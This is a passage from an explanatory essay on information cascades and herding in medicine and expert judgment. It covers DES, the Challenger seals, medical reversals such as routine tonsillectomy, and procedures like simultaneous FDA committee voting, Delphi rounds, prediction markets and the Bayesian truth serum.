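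A larger or longer trial might also have missed the cancer. Fewer than one in 1,000 exposed daughters developed it, so researchers following 1,000 of them for twenty years would have had at least a 37 per cent chance of finding no cases. Doctors noticed it partly because it was almost unknown in young women and partly by luck, because several cases appeared at one Boston hospital, in an area where the Smiths' early work had made DES common. Ibarreta and Swan think that if the same patients had gone to different hospitals, doctors might never have noticed the link.

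The more common harms were even easier to miss. Many DES daughters had abnormalities of the reproductive tract that raised their risk of miscarriage and premature birth, but doctors could see some of these only with a special examination. Few doctors had reason to do one until the cancers made them suspicious.

The US Food and Drug Administration warned against using DES in pregnancy in November 1971. One estimate is that 4.8 million pregnant American women had taken it by then. Dutch authorities did not advise against it until 1974, and French authorities added a warning to the label only in 1977. Doctors had voiced concern much earlier, including one who believed in the drug but cautioned in 1948 that it might have "latent effects" on the child's reproductive system. For the next two decades, the absence of visible cancers could not rule out such harm, because too few of the children had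 reached the age at which it would show.

### Twenty-four successful flights

Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, shuttle managers had come to treat a visible warning as reassurance. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to reach them, but engineers found damaged rings after several flights, beginning with the second in 1981. Each time the shuttle returned safely, managers became more willing to accept the damage on the next flight.

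Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. On one flight, the gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. Managers concluded that the seal had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design did not allow for any erosion, so the damage showed that engineers did not understand how the seal behaved.

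The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Even if every flight had been an equally good test, that record would have put the upper bound on the chance of disaster at about 12 per cent per flight. Feynman reported that some managers put the risk at one in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. By the rule of three, it would take about 300,000 flights without a disaster to support the managers' figure.

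The flights also weren't equally good tests of the seals, because cold stiffened the rings. Challenger's last launch took place at 36°F (2°C), about 15°F colder than any of the 24 successful launches before it. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against launching, but their managers overruled them.

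## Were reversed medical treatments spread by imitation?

DES was one of many treatments that doctors adopted widely before anyone had tested them well. A medical reversal occurs when a better trial finds that an established treatment is no better than the alternative, or is worse. Economists have suggested since 1992 that cascades spread such treatments. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe surgical fashions only as a "possible example" of a cascade, arising when physicians rely on their colleagues' practices.

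For a treatment to have spread through an information cascade, doctors must have adopted it partly by setting aside their own evidence against it. Its use should also have been easy to overturn unless something else sustained it.

### Routine tonsillectomy

In the early twentieth century, many doctors believed that an infected part of the body could spread disease to the rest. Time's *Medicine*, a report from the 1930s, credits Frank Billings of Chicago with persuading the profession that such "focal infections" often caused rheumatism, heart disease and kidney disease. The tonsils were an obvious possible source. Surgeons could point to children who got better after their tonsils were removed, though many would have got better anyway.

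Tonsillectomy spread fast. In two towns in Westchester County, New York, the share of boys whose tonsils had been removed by age five rose from 4 to 18 to 42 per cent over three birth cohorts (*Changes in the Risk of Tonsillectomy Over the Period*). In the early 1920s the paediatrician Albert Kaiser organised a campaign in Rochester, New York, in which surgeons operated on 10,000 of the city's 50,000 children in five months (*Diagnosis and Treatment*). British surgeons removed the tonsils of more than 80,000 schoolchildren in 1927 (Dwyer-Hemmings, 2018, *‘A Wicked Operation’?*).

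Randomised trials came only decades later. They found that the operation helped some children, but doctors had been wrong to perform it on so many who had little to gain. Among children with very frequent throat infections, such as seven or more in a year, those who had surgery got fewer infections over the next two years. But many of the children who didn't have surgery improved too, and 14 per cent of those who did had complications. HealthDay's *Most Tonsillectomies Aren't Worth It* (2004) describes a Dutch study of 300 mildly affected children, half of whom had surgery. Those who had surgery got slightly fewer fevers and infections for six months, but had no advantage over the following 18 months.

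### The New York schoolchildren

In the 1930s the American Child Health Association took a random sample of 1,000 New York schoolchildren. *Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence* reports that they were about 11 years old and that 61 per cent had already lost their tonsils. School doctors examined the remaining 389 and recommended surgery for 174. The association sent the other 215 to a new group of doctors, and those who still had no recommendation to a third group. It wanted to make sure it found every child who needed the operation, according to John Wennberg's *Tracking Medicine*, quoted by Safer Healthcare Ireland (2011). The figures for the second and third rounds come from Universität Hamburg's *"Ärztliche Kunst" oder Evidenz-basierte Entscheidungen*.

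| Examination | Children examined | Recommended for surgery |
|---|---|---|
| First | 389 | 174 (45%) |
| Second | 215 | 99 (46%) |
| Third | 116 | 51 (44%) |

After three rounds, only 65 of the original 1,000 children had neither lost their tonsils nor been told to.

A lottery would have produced almost the same numbers. If every examination gave a child a 45 per cent chance of a recommendation, whatever the state of their tonsils, the number left after three rounds would be

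389 × 0.55³ ≈ 65

On this reading, the doctors agreed on how many children needed surgery but not on which ones. Each verdict was a signal that was correct only about half the time, so even pooling the verdicts would have helped little. A parent who asked three doctors had an 83 per cent chance of hearing at least one recommend an operation.

The doctors may have been more consistent than that. If they all ranked children in the same order, for example by tonsil size, and each group recommended surgery for the worst 45 per cent of the children it saw, the table would look the same. To separate the two explanations, the association would have had to send the later doctors some of the children already chosen for surgery as well. Either way, the doctors had no fixed standard for deciding when a child needed the operation.

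*Do physicians have a bias toward action?* (1991) describes an attempt to repeat the study with modern paediatricians and written cases. The first reviewers rated how likely they would be to act in each case. Other doctors then saw the cases in which the first reviewers had been least inclined to act, and were more willing than those reviewers to insert ear tubes. They also seemed more willing to order X-rays, though that difference could have been chance. Later doctors were no less willing than the first reviewers to act in the cases where those reviewers had been most inclined to do so. If doctors were only judging each case against the others in front of them, they should have been more cautious than the first reviewers in these cases.

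The later New York doctors shared an expectation that nearly half of the children they saw would need surgery. They were not copying earlier verdicts, since copying would have meant leaving the children alone. They may have acquired the expectation from teachers and colleagues, but the study doesn't show how. Having them examine the children separately could not remove it, because every doctor already held it.

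### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers. Studies in the 1970s and early 1980s found that patients with many of these beats were more likely to die suddenly. In the mid-1980s, US regulators approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, for rhythm disorders. The drugs removed most of the extra beats, and doctors could see this on a heart monitor. By 1989, roughly 200,000 Americans were taking them, although nobody had shown that removing the beats prevented deaths.

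In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), researchers first tried the drugs on each patient to find one that suppressed the extra beats. If they found one, they randomly assigned the patient to take either that drug or a dummy pill. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking the dummy pill. The drugs had more than doubled the death rate among patients whose extra beats they suppressed.

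The researchers stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. Prescriptions fell steeply within months, and the maker of encainide withdrew it in 1991. Doctors still use flecainide, but for other patients.

Individual doctors could hardly have discovered the harm themselves. A doctor who treated 20 such patients for ten months would expect 1.7 deaths with the drugs and 0.7 without them. One extra death among people who have recently had heart attacks would not look suspicious.

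Better evidence existed, but hardly anyone knew about it. In 1980, British researchers tested a related drug, lorcainide, on about 95 heart attack patients. Nine of the patients who took it died, compared with one of those who took a placebo. The researchers thought the difference might be due to chance, and the company dropped the drug for commercial reasons, so the researchers did not publish the result until 1993. They then acknowledged that it might have given an early warning.

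### Hormones to protect the heart

Doctors first prescribed oestrogen to relieve the symptoms of menopause. By the early 1990s, large observational studies had found that women who took it had about half as much coronary heart disease as women who didn't. Oestrogen also improved cholesterol levels, which gave the finding a plausible explanation. But the women who took oestrogen tended to be wealthier and healthier to begin with, and were more likely to see a doctor regularly.

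Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) report in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials* that hormone treatments were the most commonly prescribed medications by the 1990s. American pharmacies filled 58 million prescriptions for them in 1995 and 90 million in 1999, enough for about 15 million women.

In 1998 a randomised trial of 2,763 women who already had heart disease found that hormones did not reduce their heart attacks, but prescriptions stayed near their peak. The Women's Health Initiative tested oestrogen plus a progestin on 16,608 mostly healthy women, and stopped that trial in July 2002 after an average of 5.2 years. For every 10,000 women treated for a year, there were 37 cases of coronary disease with hormones and 30 without. Hormones also caused about eight more strokes and eight more invasive breast cancers, but prevented five hip fractures and six colorectal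 cancers.

Within a year, prescriptions for the combined pill used in the trial fell by two thirds. Doctors kept prescribing hormones for symptoms, and researchers still debate whether women who start soon after menopause fare better. The trial's overall results did not support giving hormones to prevent heart disease.

The harm from the combined pill was even harder to see in a single practice than the harm from the heart drugs. A doctor who prescribed the pill to 200 women for five years would have caused, on average, less than one extra case of coronary disease.

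### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

Larger doses of chemotherapy kill more cancer cells, but they also destroy the bone marrow that makes blood. In the 1980s, cancer doctors began to collect some of a patient's marrow, give her a very high dose and then return the marrow. In early studies without randomised comparison groups, women with advanced breast cancer seemed to do much better than similar patients in the past. But the doctors had chosen women who were fit enough to survive the treatment and whose cancer had already responded to ordinary chemotherapy, and such women would have lived longer than average anyway.

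By the end of the 1990s, more than 30,000 American women had received the treatment, only about a thousand of them in randomised trials. Many insurers at first refused to pay for it because they considered it experimental. In 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million to the family of Nelene Fox, whose insurer had refused to cover her transplant, and more insurers then agreed to pay. Several states required insurers to cover it.

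The spread of the treatment delayed the evidence against it. A woman who could get a transplant at her local hospital had little reason to join a trial that gave her only a 50% chance of getting one.

In May 1999, researchers presented five trials at a cancer conference. Four showed no clear survival benefit. In one of these, an American trial of women with metastatic cancer, 32 per cent of those given a transplant were alive after three years, compared with 38 per cent of those given ordinary chemotherapy. The fifth trial, by the South African oncologist Werner Bezwoda, reported a large benefit. American investigators visited his hospital early in 2000 and found that he had misrepresented his results. Within about two years of the conference, doctors had largely stopped using the treatment for breast cancer.

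### How often trials overturn established treatments

These four cases are famous, so they cannot show how common reversals are. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 found it no better than a lesser alternative, 138 confirmed that it was better, and the rest were inconclusive.

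Herrera-Perez and colleagues found 396 reversals (13 per cent) among 3,017 randomised trials in three leading journals. But 1,373 of those trials tested new treatments, which cannot be reversed because they are not yet established. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, the share was 24 per cent. A later count for cancer treatments, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals*, found a lower rate.

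| Count | Period | Studies of established practices | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 (40%) |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 (24%) |
| Oncology journals | 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 (13%) |

These figures don't measure the share of all medical practices that don't work, because researchers tend to test practices that someone already doubts, and leading journals may favour surprising results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 common treatments are useless, and researchers test half of the useless ones but only a tenth of the others. Then 50 of their 140 trials, or 36 per cent, would be reversals, although only 10 per cent of the treatments are useless.

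The counts also do not show how widely doctors had used a treatment. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if it was in guidelines or if they could show that doctors used it outside trials, even occasionally. Systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, confirmed 53 per cent of the reversals and were inconclusive for 28 per cent. The rest had no systematic review. Most importantly, the counts do not show why doctors adopted the treatments.

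### How slowly doctors stop

Doctors abandoned the heart drugs within months and transplants within a couple of years, but tonsillectomy declined over decades. Kaiser, who had organised the Rochester campaign, told a medical meeting in the 1930s that "too much was promised by physicians". But British school health authorities counted 96,262 tonsillectomies in 1948, more than in 1927. By the end of the 1970s, according to Dwyer-Hemmings, people inside and outside the profession widely regarded the operation as a "dangerous fad".

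Tonsillectomy was harder to give up partly because it helps some children, so doctors must still judge each case. In 2015 a German guideline set much stricter criteria. *Effect of the German tonsillitis guideline on indication for tonsil surgery* covers all 1,398 patients who had tonsil surgery for recurrent tonsillitis in the hospitals of one state, Thuringia, in 2011, 2015 and 2019. The rate of surgery fell from 28.6 per 100,000 people in 2011 to 23.6 in 2015 and 11.6 in 2019. The share of these patients who had taken antibiotics for at least six bouts of tonsillitis in the previous year rose from 13 per cent in 2015, but was still only 36 per cent in 2019, four years after the guideline.

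Elsewhere the operation has become more common again. In Australia the rate rose from 156.5 per 100,000 people in 2000–01 to 264.4 in 2016–17, according to *Reference rate for post-tonsillectomy haemorrhage in Australia*. Many children now have the operation for breathing problems during sleep, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that doctors returned to the old mistake.

Herrera-Perez and colleagues write that it is hard to persuade practitioners to give up an established practice even after a trial has shown that it doesn't work. They recommend testing treatments before they become widespread, which would also avoid the trouble the transplant trials had recruiting patients.

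### Copying or a shared mistake?

All four treatments had a persuasive rationale and some apparently favourable evidence that every doctor could read about. Most also had other support.

| Treatment | Why it seemed to work | What else sustained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tonsillectomy | Theory of focal infection; children who recovered anyway | Fees, school inspections, parents' requests |
| Heart rhythm drugs | Extra beats predicted death, and the drugs removed them | Promotion by manufacturers |
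| Hormones | Women who took them had less heart disease | Promotion; relief of menopausal symptoms |
| Transplants | Selected patients outlived earlier patients | Hospital income, patients' demands, lawsuits against insurers |

The heart drugs and hormones are poor examples of a cascade. A doctor who followed colleagues in prescribing them ignored little contrary evidence, because a single practice could produce hardly any. If every doctor had decided alone after reading the same journals, most would probably have prescribed them anyway. Doctors agreed mainly because they acted on the same few misleading studies, a pattern Bikhchandani and Sharma call spurious herding. Pooling what individual doctors knew would not have corrected the error without a fair comparison group.

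The transplant doctors had something closer to private signals, their own patients' results, but these were misleading in the same direction as the published studies. Insurers' doubts were public, and courts and legislatures overrode them. Fear of lawsuits clearly mattered here, though the main defendants were insurers. There is little sign that it drove the use of the other three treatments, even though following custom can protect a doctor in court.

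Tonsillectomy fits a cascade better in one respect, since doctors could see that many children with large tonsils were healthy. Some objected early, including the London surgeon T. B. Layton, who published against the operation from 1914. But if imitation alone had sustained the practice, the doubts of the 1930s should have weakened it more. Dwyer-Hemmings argues that financial and structural incentives contributed more than the theory of focal infection. In Britain, school medical inspections found more children with supposedly diseased tonsils, national insurance helped families pay, and surgeons earned a fee for each operation. The operation also helped justify the new specialty of ear, nose and throat surgery.

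Payment cannot explain everything, because doctors also made different choices for their own children. Dartmouth Medicine reports that, in a sample of Californian physicians, the children of paediatricians had fewer tonsillectomies than the children of other doctors. Wennberg attributed this to differences in opinion between specialties. Paediatricians may simply have known more about childhood infections and understood the evidence better than other doctors did.

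Parents also influenced one another. In a 1937 *Daily Express* cartoon, a modern Briton urges a visiting caveman to have his appendix and tonsils out because "everybody does". Surgeons who opposed tonsillectomy often blamed parents for requesting it, but Dwyer-Hemmings warns that parents had no voice in the medical journals and were convenient scapegoats.

The speed of the reversals is weak evidence for or against imitation. A little new evidence can overturn a cascade, but hormone prescriptions held steady after the discouraging trial of 1998 and fell only after the much larger trial of 2002. Use of the heart drugs fell after CAST. The evidence from CAST and the 2002 trial was so strong that it would have changed the minds even of doctors who had never copied anyone.

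### Signs that doctors follow one another

Direct evidence of influence comes from studies of who adopts a new drug and when. In *Medical Innovation* (1966), Coleman, Katz and Menzel traced how the antibiotic tetracycline spread among 125 doctors in four Illinois towns in the 1950s. Doctors with more ties to colleagues started prescribing it sooner. The study became a textbook case of social contagion, but when Van den Bulte and Lilien reanalysed the data in *Medical Innovation Revisited* (2001) and accounted for the manufacturers' advertising, the effect of colleagues disappeared.

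Ten years later, Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente studied a new drug for a chronic viral infection in three American cities. They found that doctors influenced one another, even after accounting for visits from sales representatives, and that colleagues who prescribed more of the drug had more influence. But doctors who know each other also discuss their experiences and results, and researchers cannot tell from prescription records whether anyone set private evidence aside.

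Regional differences in tonsillectomy rates are another clue. In the early 1970s, Wennberg found that about 20 per cent of children in one Vermont town had lost their tonsils by age 15. The Lown Institute's *New study reveals long-term risks of tonsillectomy* puts the figure for the next town at 60 per cent, while The Incidental Economist's *What the Reduction in Tonsillectomies Teaches Us About Medicine* puts it at about 70 per cent. The children's throats are unlikely to have differed that much. Path dependence would lead neighbouring groups to settle on different practices in this way.

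Yet each town had only a few doctors, so one who firmly believed in surgery could have produced a high rate even if no doctor copied another. Such differences between areas have also lasted much longer than a fragile fashion should. They existed among English and Welsh school districts in the 1930s, and a 2015 government report found that rates varied 6.5-fold between areas of Australia, as *Sociodemographic associations of geographic variation in paediatric tonsillectomy and adenoidectomy* notes.

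When Wennberg showed the Vermont doctors their figures, they cut back on the operation. He had told them how often other doctors did it, but had given them no new evidence about whether it worked. Their response suggests that many had not known their own practice was unusual. It also shows that doctors respond to what other doctors do, which here helped reduce unnecessary surgery.

### How a few papers can look like hundreds

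The published evidence that doctors rely on can itself depend on copying. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a belief about inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg mapped the 675 citations among 242 papers that discussed the belief.

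Ten of the papers contained the most important original data. Four of them, all from the same laboratory, supported the belief, and two of those four probably reported mostly the same data. The other six contradicted or weakened it. Three of those six reported work by independent laboratories, which examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven. The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to these data.

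Review articles then magnified the imbalance. Greenberg counted every path a reader could follow from paper to paper through citations, and found 220,553 that supported the belief. Sixty-three per cent of them ran through a single review article, which contained no original data. Some later papers also misreported their sources. Three cited a study as confirming the belief, although it had found no sign of the protein in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Others stated a hypothesis as fact, citing papers that had only proposed it.

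Greenberg calls the result an information cascade. It differs from the economists' model because the contrary evidence was in print, but most researchers either did not read it or chose not to cite it. Their mistake was closer to that of the naive farmers, since hundreds of supportive citations led back to a handful of experiments in one laboratory. When Greenberg simulated a network in which papers cited the critical findings as readily as the supportive ones, five of the six critical papers also became authorities.

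That belief was about the cause of a disease, though it also guided treatment trials and appeared in grant applications. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports a similar pattern for surgery to remove tumours that have spread from the bowel to the lungs. Researchers examined the reference lists of 51 follow-up studies of patients who had the surgery and found that supporters mostly cited one another. Only two of the studies cited an article that questioned whether the operation worked. A surgeon who checked the literature before operating would have found apparent broad agreement and very little sign of doubt. This selective citation does not show that the surgery is useless, or that surgeons ignored what they saw in their own patients.

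## Which decision procedures keep private information from being lost?

Once people have copied one another, nobody can work out from their choices what they privately knew, so a group has to collect that information before the copying starts. It can control what people see before they choose, ask them for more than a choice, or pay them for what they know.

### Choosing without seeing the others

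Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, studied the value of "guinea pigs", people who decide early without seeing one another's choices. In the village, where signals are right 70 per cent of the time, the best number of guinea pigs for a hundred farmers is about 15. The farmers then make about 7.4 mistakes on average, compared with 16 if everyone watches from the start. For a thousand farmers, the best number is only about 39, and they make about 15 mistakes instead of 156.

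As in Banerjee's similar scheme, anyone who turns out to be near the front has a reason to peek at the early choices, so someone must be able to keep them hidden.

An older approach lets everyone hear the votes but changes the order. The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE, describes the procedure of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court. In capital cases, the most junior judges gave their opinions first. The Talmud explains that a junior judge might otherwise be unwilling to contradict a senior one.

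Suppose a court has one senior judge who is right 80 per cent of the time and two juniors who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If the senior judge speaks first, each junior's best choice is to agree, and the court is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If the juniors speak first, both follow their own signals, and the senior judge's opinion matters only when the juniors disagree. The court is then wrong 17.4 per cent of the time, the same as with sealed votes.

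With several juniors, having them speak first works less well than sealed votes, because if the first two agree, the third does best to follow them, and an ordinary cascade begins among people of equal rank. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) also showed, in *Information Aggregation in Debate*, that having the least able speak first isn't always best when speakers care about looking able.

Splitting a question into parts can limit the damage from a cascade. *Social Learning of Ranking* (Haddadan and Gao, 2026) models people trying to rank many items, where each person compares one pair after seeing how earlier people ranked it. Cascades form on each pair as they do in the village, but a wrong verdict on one pair need not spoil the whole ranking. An organiser can still find a shortlist that very probably contains the best items, although its length must grow, though slowly, with the number of items.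 If the organiser can call on a few "stubborn" people who report only their own signals, the shortlist can stay the same length however many items there are.

### Voting at the same time in FDA committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has in effect run a large test of simultaneous voting. When the agency is unsure about a new drug or device, it can ask a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence, usually for a whole day, and then vote. Until the summer of 2007, members voted aloud in turn, giving their reasons as they voted. Since August 2007, they have voted at the same time, usually by pressing buttons, and explained their votes only after the count.

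The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2007) cites Banerjee's paper among its reasons for adopting simultaneous voting. The agency worried that early votes might sway later ones, perhaps subconsciously, especially in front of a passionate audience. Remarks made during the vote could also change how the remaining members understood the question. The agency decided against secret ballots because it wanted the public to know which expert held which opinion. Members therefore can't copy one another's votes, but concern for their reputations may still affect how they vote.

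Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions about drugs between 1996 and 2014. Committees were unanimous on 48 per cent of questions when members voted in turn and on 29 per cent when they voted at the same time. That difference alone doesn't prove herding, because the questions might have become harder. Newham and Midjord therefore estimated a model in which some members vote on their own judgment alone and others also consider earlier votes. The exact sequence of votes helps to tell the two types apart.

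They estimate that about half of members took earlier votes into account, but that only about 9 per cent of sequential votes were herd votes, meaning that the member would have voted differently without seeing the others. Members' own judgments usually agreed with the earlier votes. With about 13 voters per question, that is roughly one changed vote per question. Temporary members were more likely to heed earlier votes than regular members (55 against 38 per cent), and patients' representatives were the least likely (32 per cent).

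These committees were not in a full cascade, because about half of the members kept revealing their own judgments. Even so, Newham and Midjord calculate that committees are more likely to reach the right decision when members vote at the same time rather than in turn. The advantage is greatest when each member's information is poor, or when members forget that earlier voters may have been copying too.

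Unanimity may also have fallen because people prepare differently for a simultaneous vote. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 563 meetings about drugs and devices from 1999 to 2016. The researchers used software to measure the range of meaning in each discussion's words, and found that discussions became broader after the switch to simultaneous voting. Members also put more of their questions to named colleagues, and speaking time became more equal. Tian Heong Chan, one of the researchers, suggests in Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions* that members who expect to hear everyone's reasons during a sequential vote have less motive to ask for them beforehand.

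After adjusting for differences between meetings, the researchers estimate that the chance of a unanimous vote fell from about 45 to 32 per cent. They attribute just over half of this fall to broader discussion, and the remainder is too small to distinguish from chance. In Newham and Midjord's simulations, by contrast, herding alone accounts for a fall of 14 to 17 percentage points. Newham and Midjord used votes from both periods to estimate how good members' information was, so their figure for herding may include some of the effect of better discussion. But better discussion cannot easily explain why, before 2007, members' votes depended on the votes just before theirs.

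Decisions also seem to have improved. The table follows drugs that the committees endorsed and the FDA approved.

| Later event | Voting in turn | Voting together |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety or lack of benefit | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Received a first boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |

The committees endorsed 67 per cent of drugs before the change and 72 per cent after it, so they had not simply become stricter. The fall in boxed warnings remains when the researchers allow for newer drugs having had less time for problems to emerge. Withdrawals were too rare to rule out chance. The main weakness is that every committee switched on the same day, leaving no comparison group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules around the same time.

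Simultaneous voting doesn't remove every effect of order. The professional society RAPS (2013) describes a study by Broniatowski and Magee of one device committee's divided votes between 1997 and 2005. Members who spoke later were more often in the minority, whether they voted in turn or together. Simultaneous voting also can't correct an error that everyone held beforehand, like the New York doctors' expectation that nearly half of children needed their tonsils out.

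### Asking for a probability and a reason

Even an independent vote doesn't show how sure the voter is. After two adoptions in the village, Carol adopts the new seed whatever her signal. If she also had to state how likely the seed was to be better, she would say 92.7 per cent with a good signal and 70 per cent with a bad one. Dan could then work out her signal and combine it with his own, and Carol could still make the choice that was best for her. If everyone did this honestly, later farmers would learn as much as if they could see every earlier signal, and nobody would have to hide their choice.

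In July 2026 an FDA panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides (short chains of amino acids) despite a lack of substantive evidence, according to Fidler's *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (2026). A narrow majority could mean that two confident camps disagreed or that nearly everyone was close to undecided, and asking members for probabilities would show which. According to Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?*, former FDA head Robert Califf wanted to remedy what he called "gladiator votes" by having committees put more weight on discussion and less on a single yes-or-no question. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* argues for keeping the votes because they convey the members' collective advice.

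Probabilities alone don't show how much evidence a group has. Suppose two experts start from even odds and each reports a 70 per cent chance that a drug works. Their combined evidence makes the chance 84.5 per cent if they relied on separate trials, but only 70 per cent if they read the same one. To tell these cases apart, the group needs to know each expert's reasons. It should record the probabilities and reasons before any discussion, because someone who has heard a colleague's figure may adjust their own without saying so.

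### Delphi rounds and the danger of false agreement

The Delphi method collects opinions in rounds without a face-to-face meeting. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, and an organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with reasons. The experts then revise their answers, and the process repeats until opinions settle. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague and easier to change one's mind.

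The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s. In an experiment that Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The highest estimate was a hundred times the lowest in the first round, but about twice the lowest at the end. Nobody knew the right answer, so this agreement didn't show that the estimates were accurate.

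Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, tested whether such agreement can be misleading. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in a year, and paid them for accuracy. Each student answered each question five times. Between attempts, some saw the average of their group's estimates, some saw every estimate, and others saw neither.

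The estimates of students who saw others' answers became more similar, but their collective estimate did not become reliably more accurate. Sometimes the range narrowed so much that the true value lay near its edge or outside it. These students also became more confident. A decision maker who saw only the last round would have seen more agreement and confidence than in the first round, even though the evidence was no better.

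Lorenz and his co-authors measured the group's accuracy. Farrell pointed out in a reply the same year that individual students did improve, because those with extreme estimates moved towards the middle. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) later found that group averages also improved when people saw only a few others' estimates and nobody was especially prominent. People with poor estimates tended to revise them more, so the average moved towards the better estimates. When everyone could see one central person's estimate, the group tended to move towards it, whether or not it was good.

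The students in Zurich saw figures but no reasons. Rowe and Wright (1996) compared these two kinds of feedback in a forecasting experiment. People who received reasons changed their forecasts less often than those who received only figures, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. In a review, Rowe and Wright (2001) found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate first answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two. The first-round answers are still worth keeping because they are the only ones made without influence from others in the group.

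### Paying for accurate forecasts

All these procedures rely on people giving honest answers. If the truth will come out, a group can pay for honesty with a scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability r and loses (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. A forecaster who really believes the probability is q expects to lose

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²

This is smallest when r equals q, so honesty is the best policy for someone who cares only about the score.

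A prediction market achieves something similar through trade. People buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If the price is 50 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 70 per cent chance expects to gain 20 cents by buying. The purchase pushes up the price, which then reflects some of what the buyer knew. As in the asset market described earlier, copying earlier buyers is no longer a bargain once the price has risen.

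The longest record comes from the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people bet small sums on elections by trading contracts. Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008) compared the market's prices with 964 polls from five American presidential elections and found that the market was closer to the final result 74 per cent of the time. But a poll measures opinion on the day it is taken, and early leads tend to shrink. Erikson and Wlezien (2008) corrected the polls for such known patterns and found that they then did better than the market.

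Companies have also used prediction markets internally. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and a third firm, and found that their forecasts had an average squared error as much as 25 per cent lower than those of the firms' own experts. Prices were somewhat biased towards outcomes good for the employer, though less so over time.

A market needs enough traders with different information, and it needs an outcome that settles the bets. Markets work poorly for questions about harm that takes twenty years to appear, because few people will tie up their money for that long. Bets about an option that nobody tries can't pay out. In the village that wrongly rejected the new seed, for example, there would be no harvest to settle a contract on its yield.

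### Rewarding honesty when nobody can check the answer

The "Bayesian truth serum" that Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004 needs no outcome. It asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. People earn more if their answer proves more common than the group predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

Here the average is a geometric mean, and a separate payment rewards accurate predictions.

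The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who dislikes a film usually expects more people to dislike it than a fan does. Fans' lower estimates reduce the group's average prediction, so the person who disliked the film will likely expect "I disliked it" to be more common than the group predicts. The same applies to a fan's answer, so each person does best by answering honestly if they expect the others to do so too.

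Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) used the same two questions to find the right answer to a factual question. Their method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but many of them also expect most people to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, and the method picks it even though most people answered yes.

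A numerical example shows how this can keep a minority's evidence from being lost. Suppose a treatment is equally likely to work or not. If it works, 90 per cent of doctors see their patients do well. If it doesn't, 60 per cent still do, because many patients recover anyway. A doctor whose patients did well puts the chance that the treatment works at 60 per cent and predicts that 78 per cent of doctors will say it works. A doctor whose patients did badly puts the chance at 20 per cent and predicts that 66 per cent will say it works.

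| | Treatment works | Treatment doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Share of doctors who say it works | 90% | 60% |
| Average prediction of that share | 77% | 73% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | It works | It doesn't work |
| Score for saying it works | +0.16 | −0.20 |
| Score for saying it doesn't | −0.83 | +0.42 |

A majority vote approves the treatment in both cases, but the surprisingly popular answer is right in both. Doctors also expect to score higher by answering honestly. A doctor whose patients did badly expects to score 0.17 by saying so and −0.12 by joining the majority. A doctor whose patients did well expects 0.02 from an honest answer and −0.33 from a false one.

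Prelec and his co-authors tested the method on 490 questions, including trivia, the prices of artworks and doctors' judgments of skin lesions. It made 21 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) used the truth serum to ask more than 2,000 psychologists about dubious research practices, with donations to charity as the reward. Of those given this incentive, 1.7 per cent admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6 per cent of the others.

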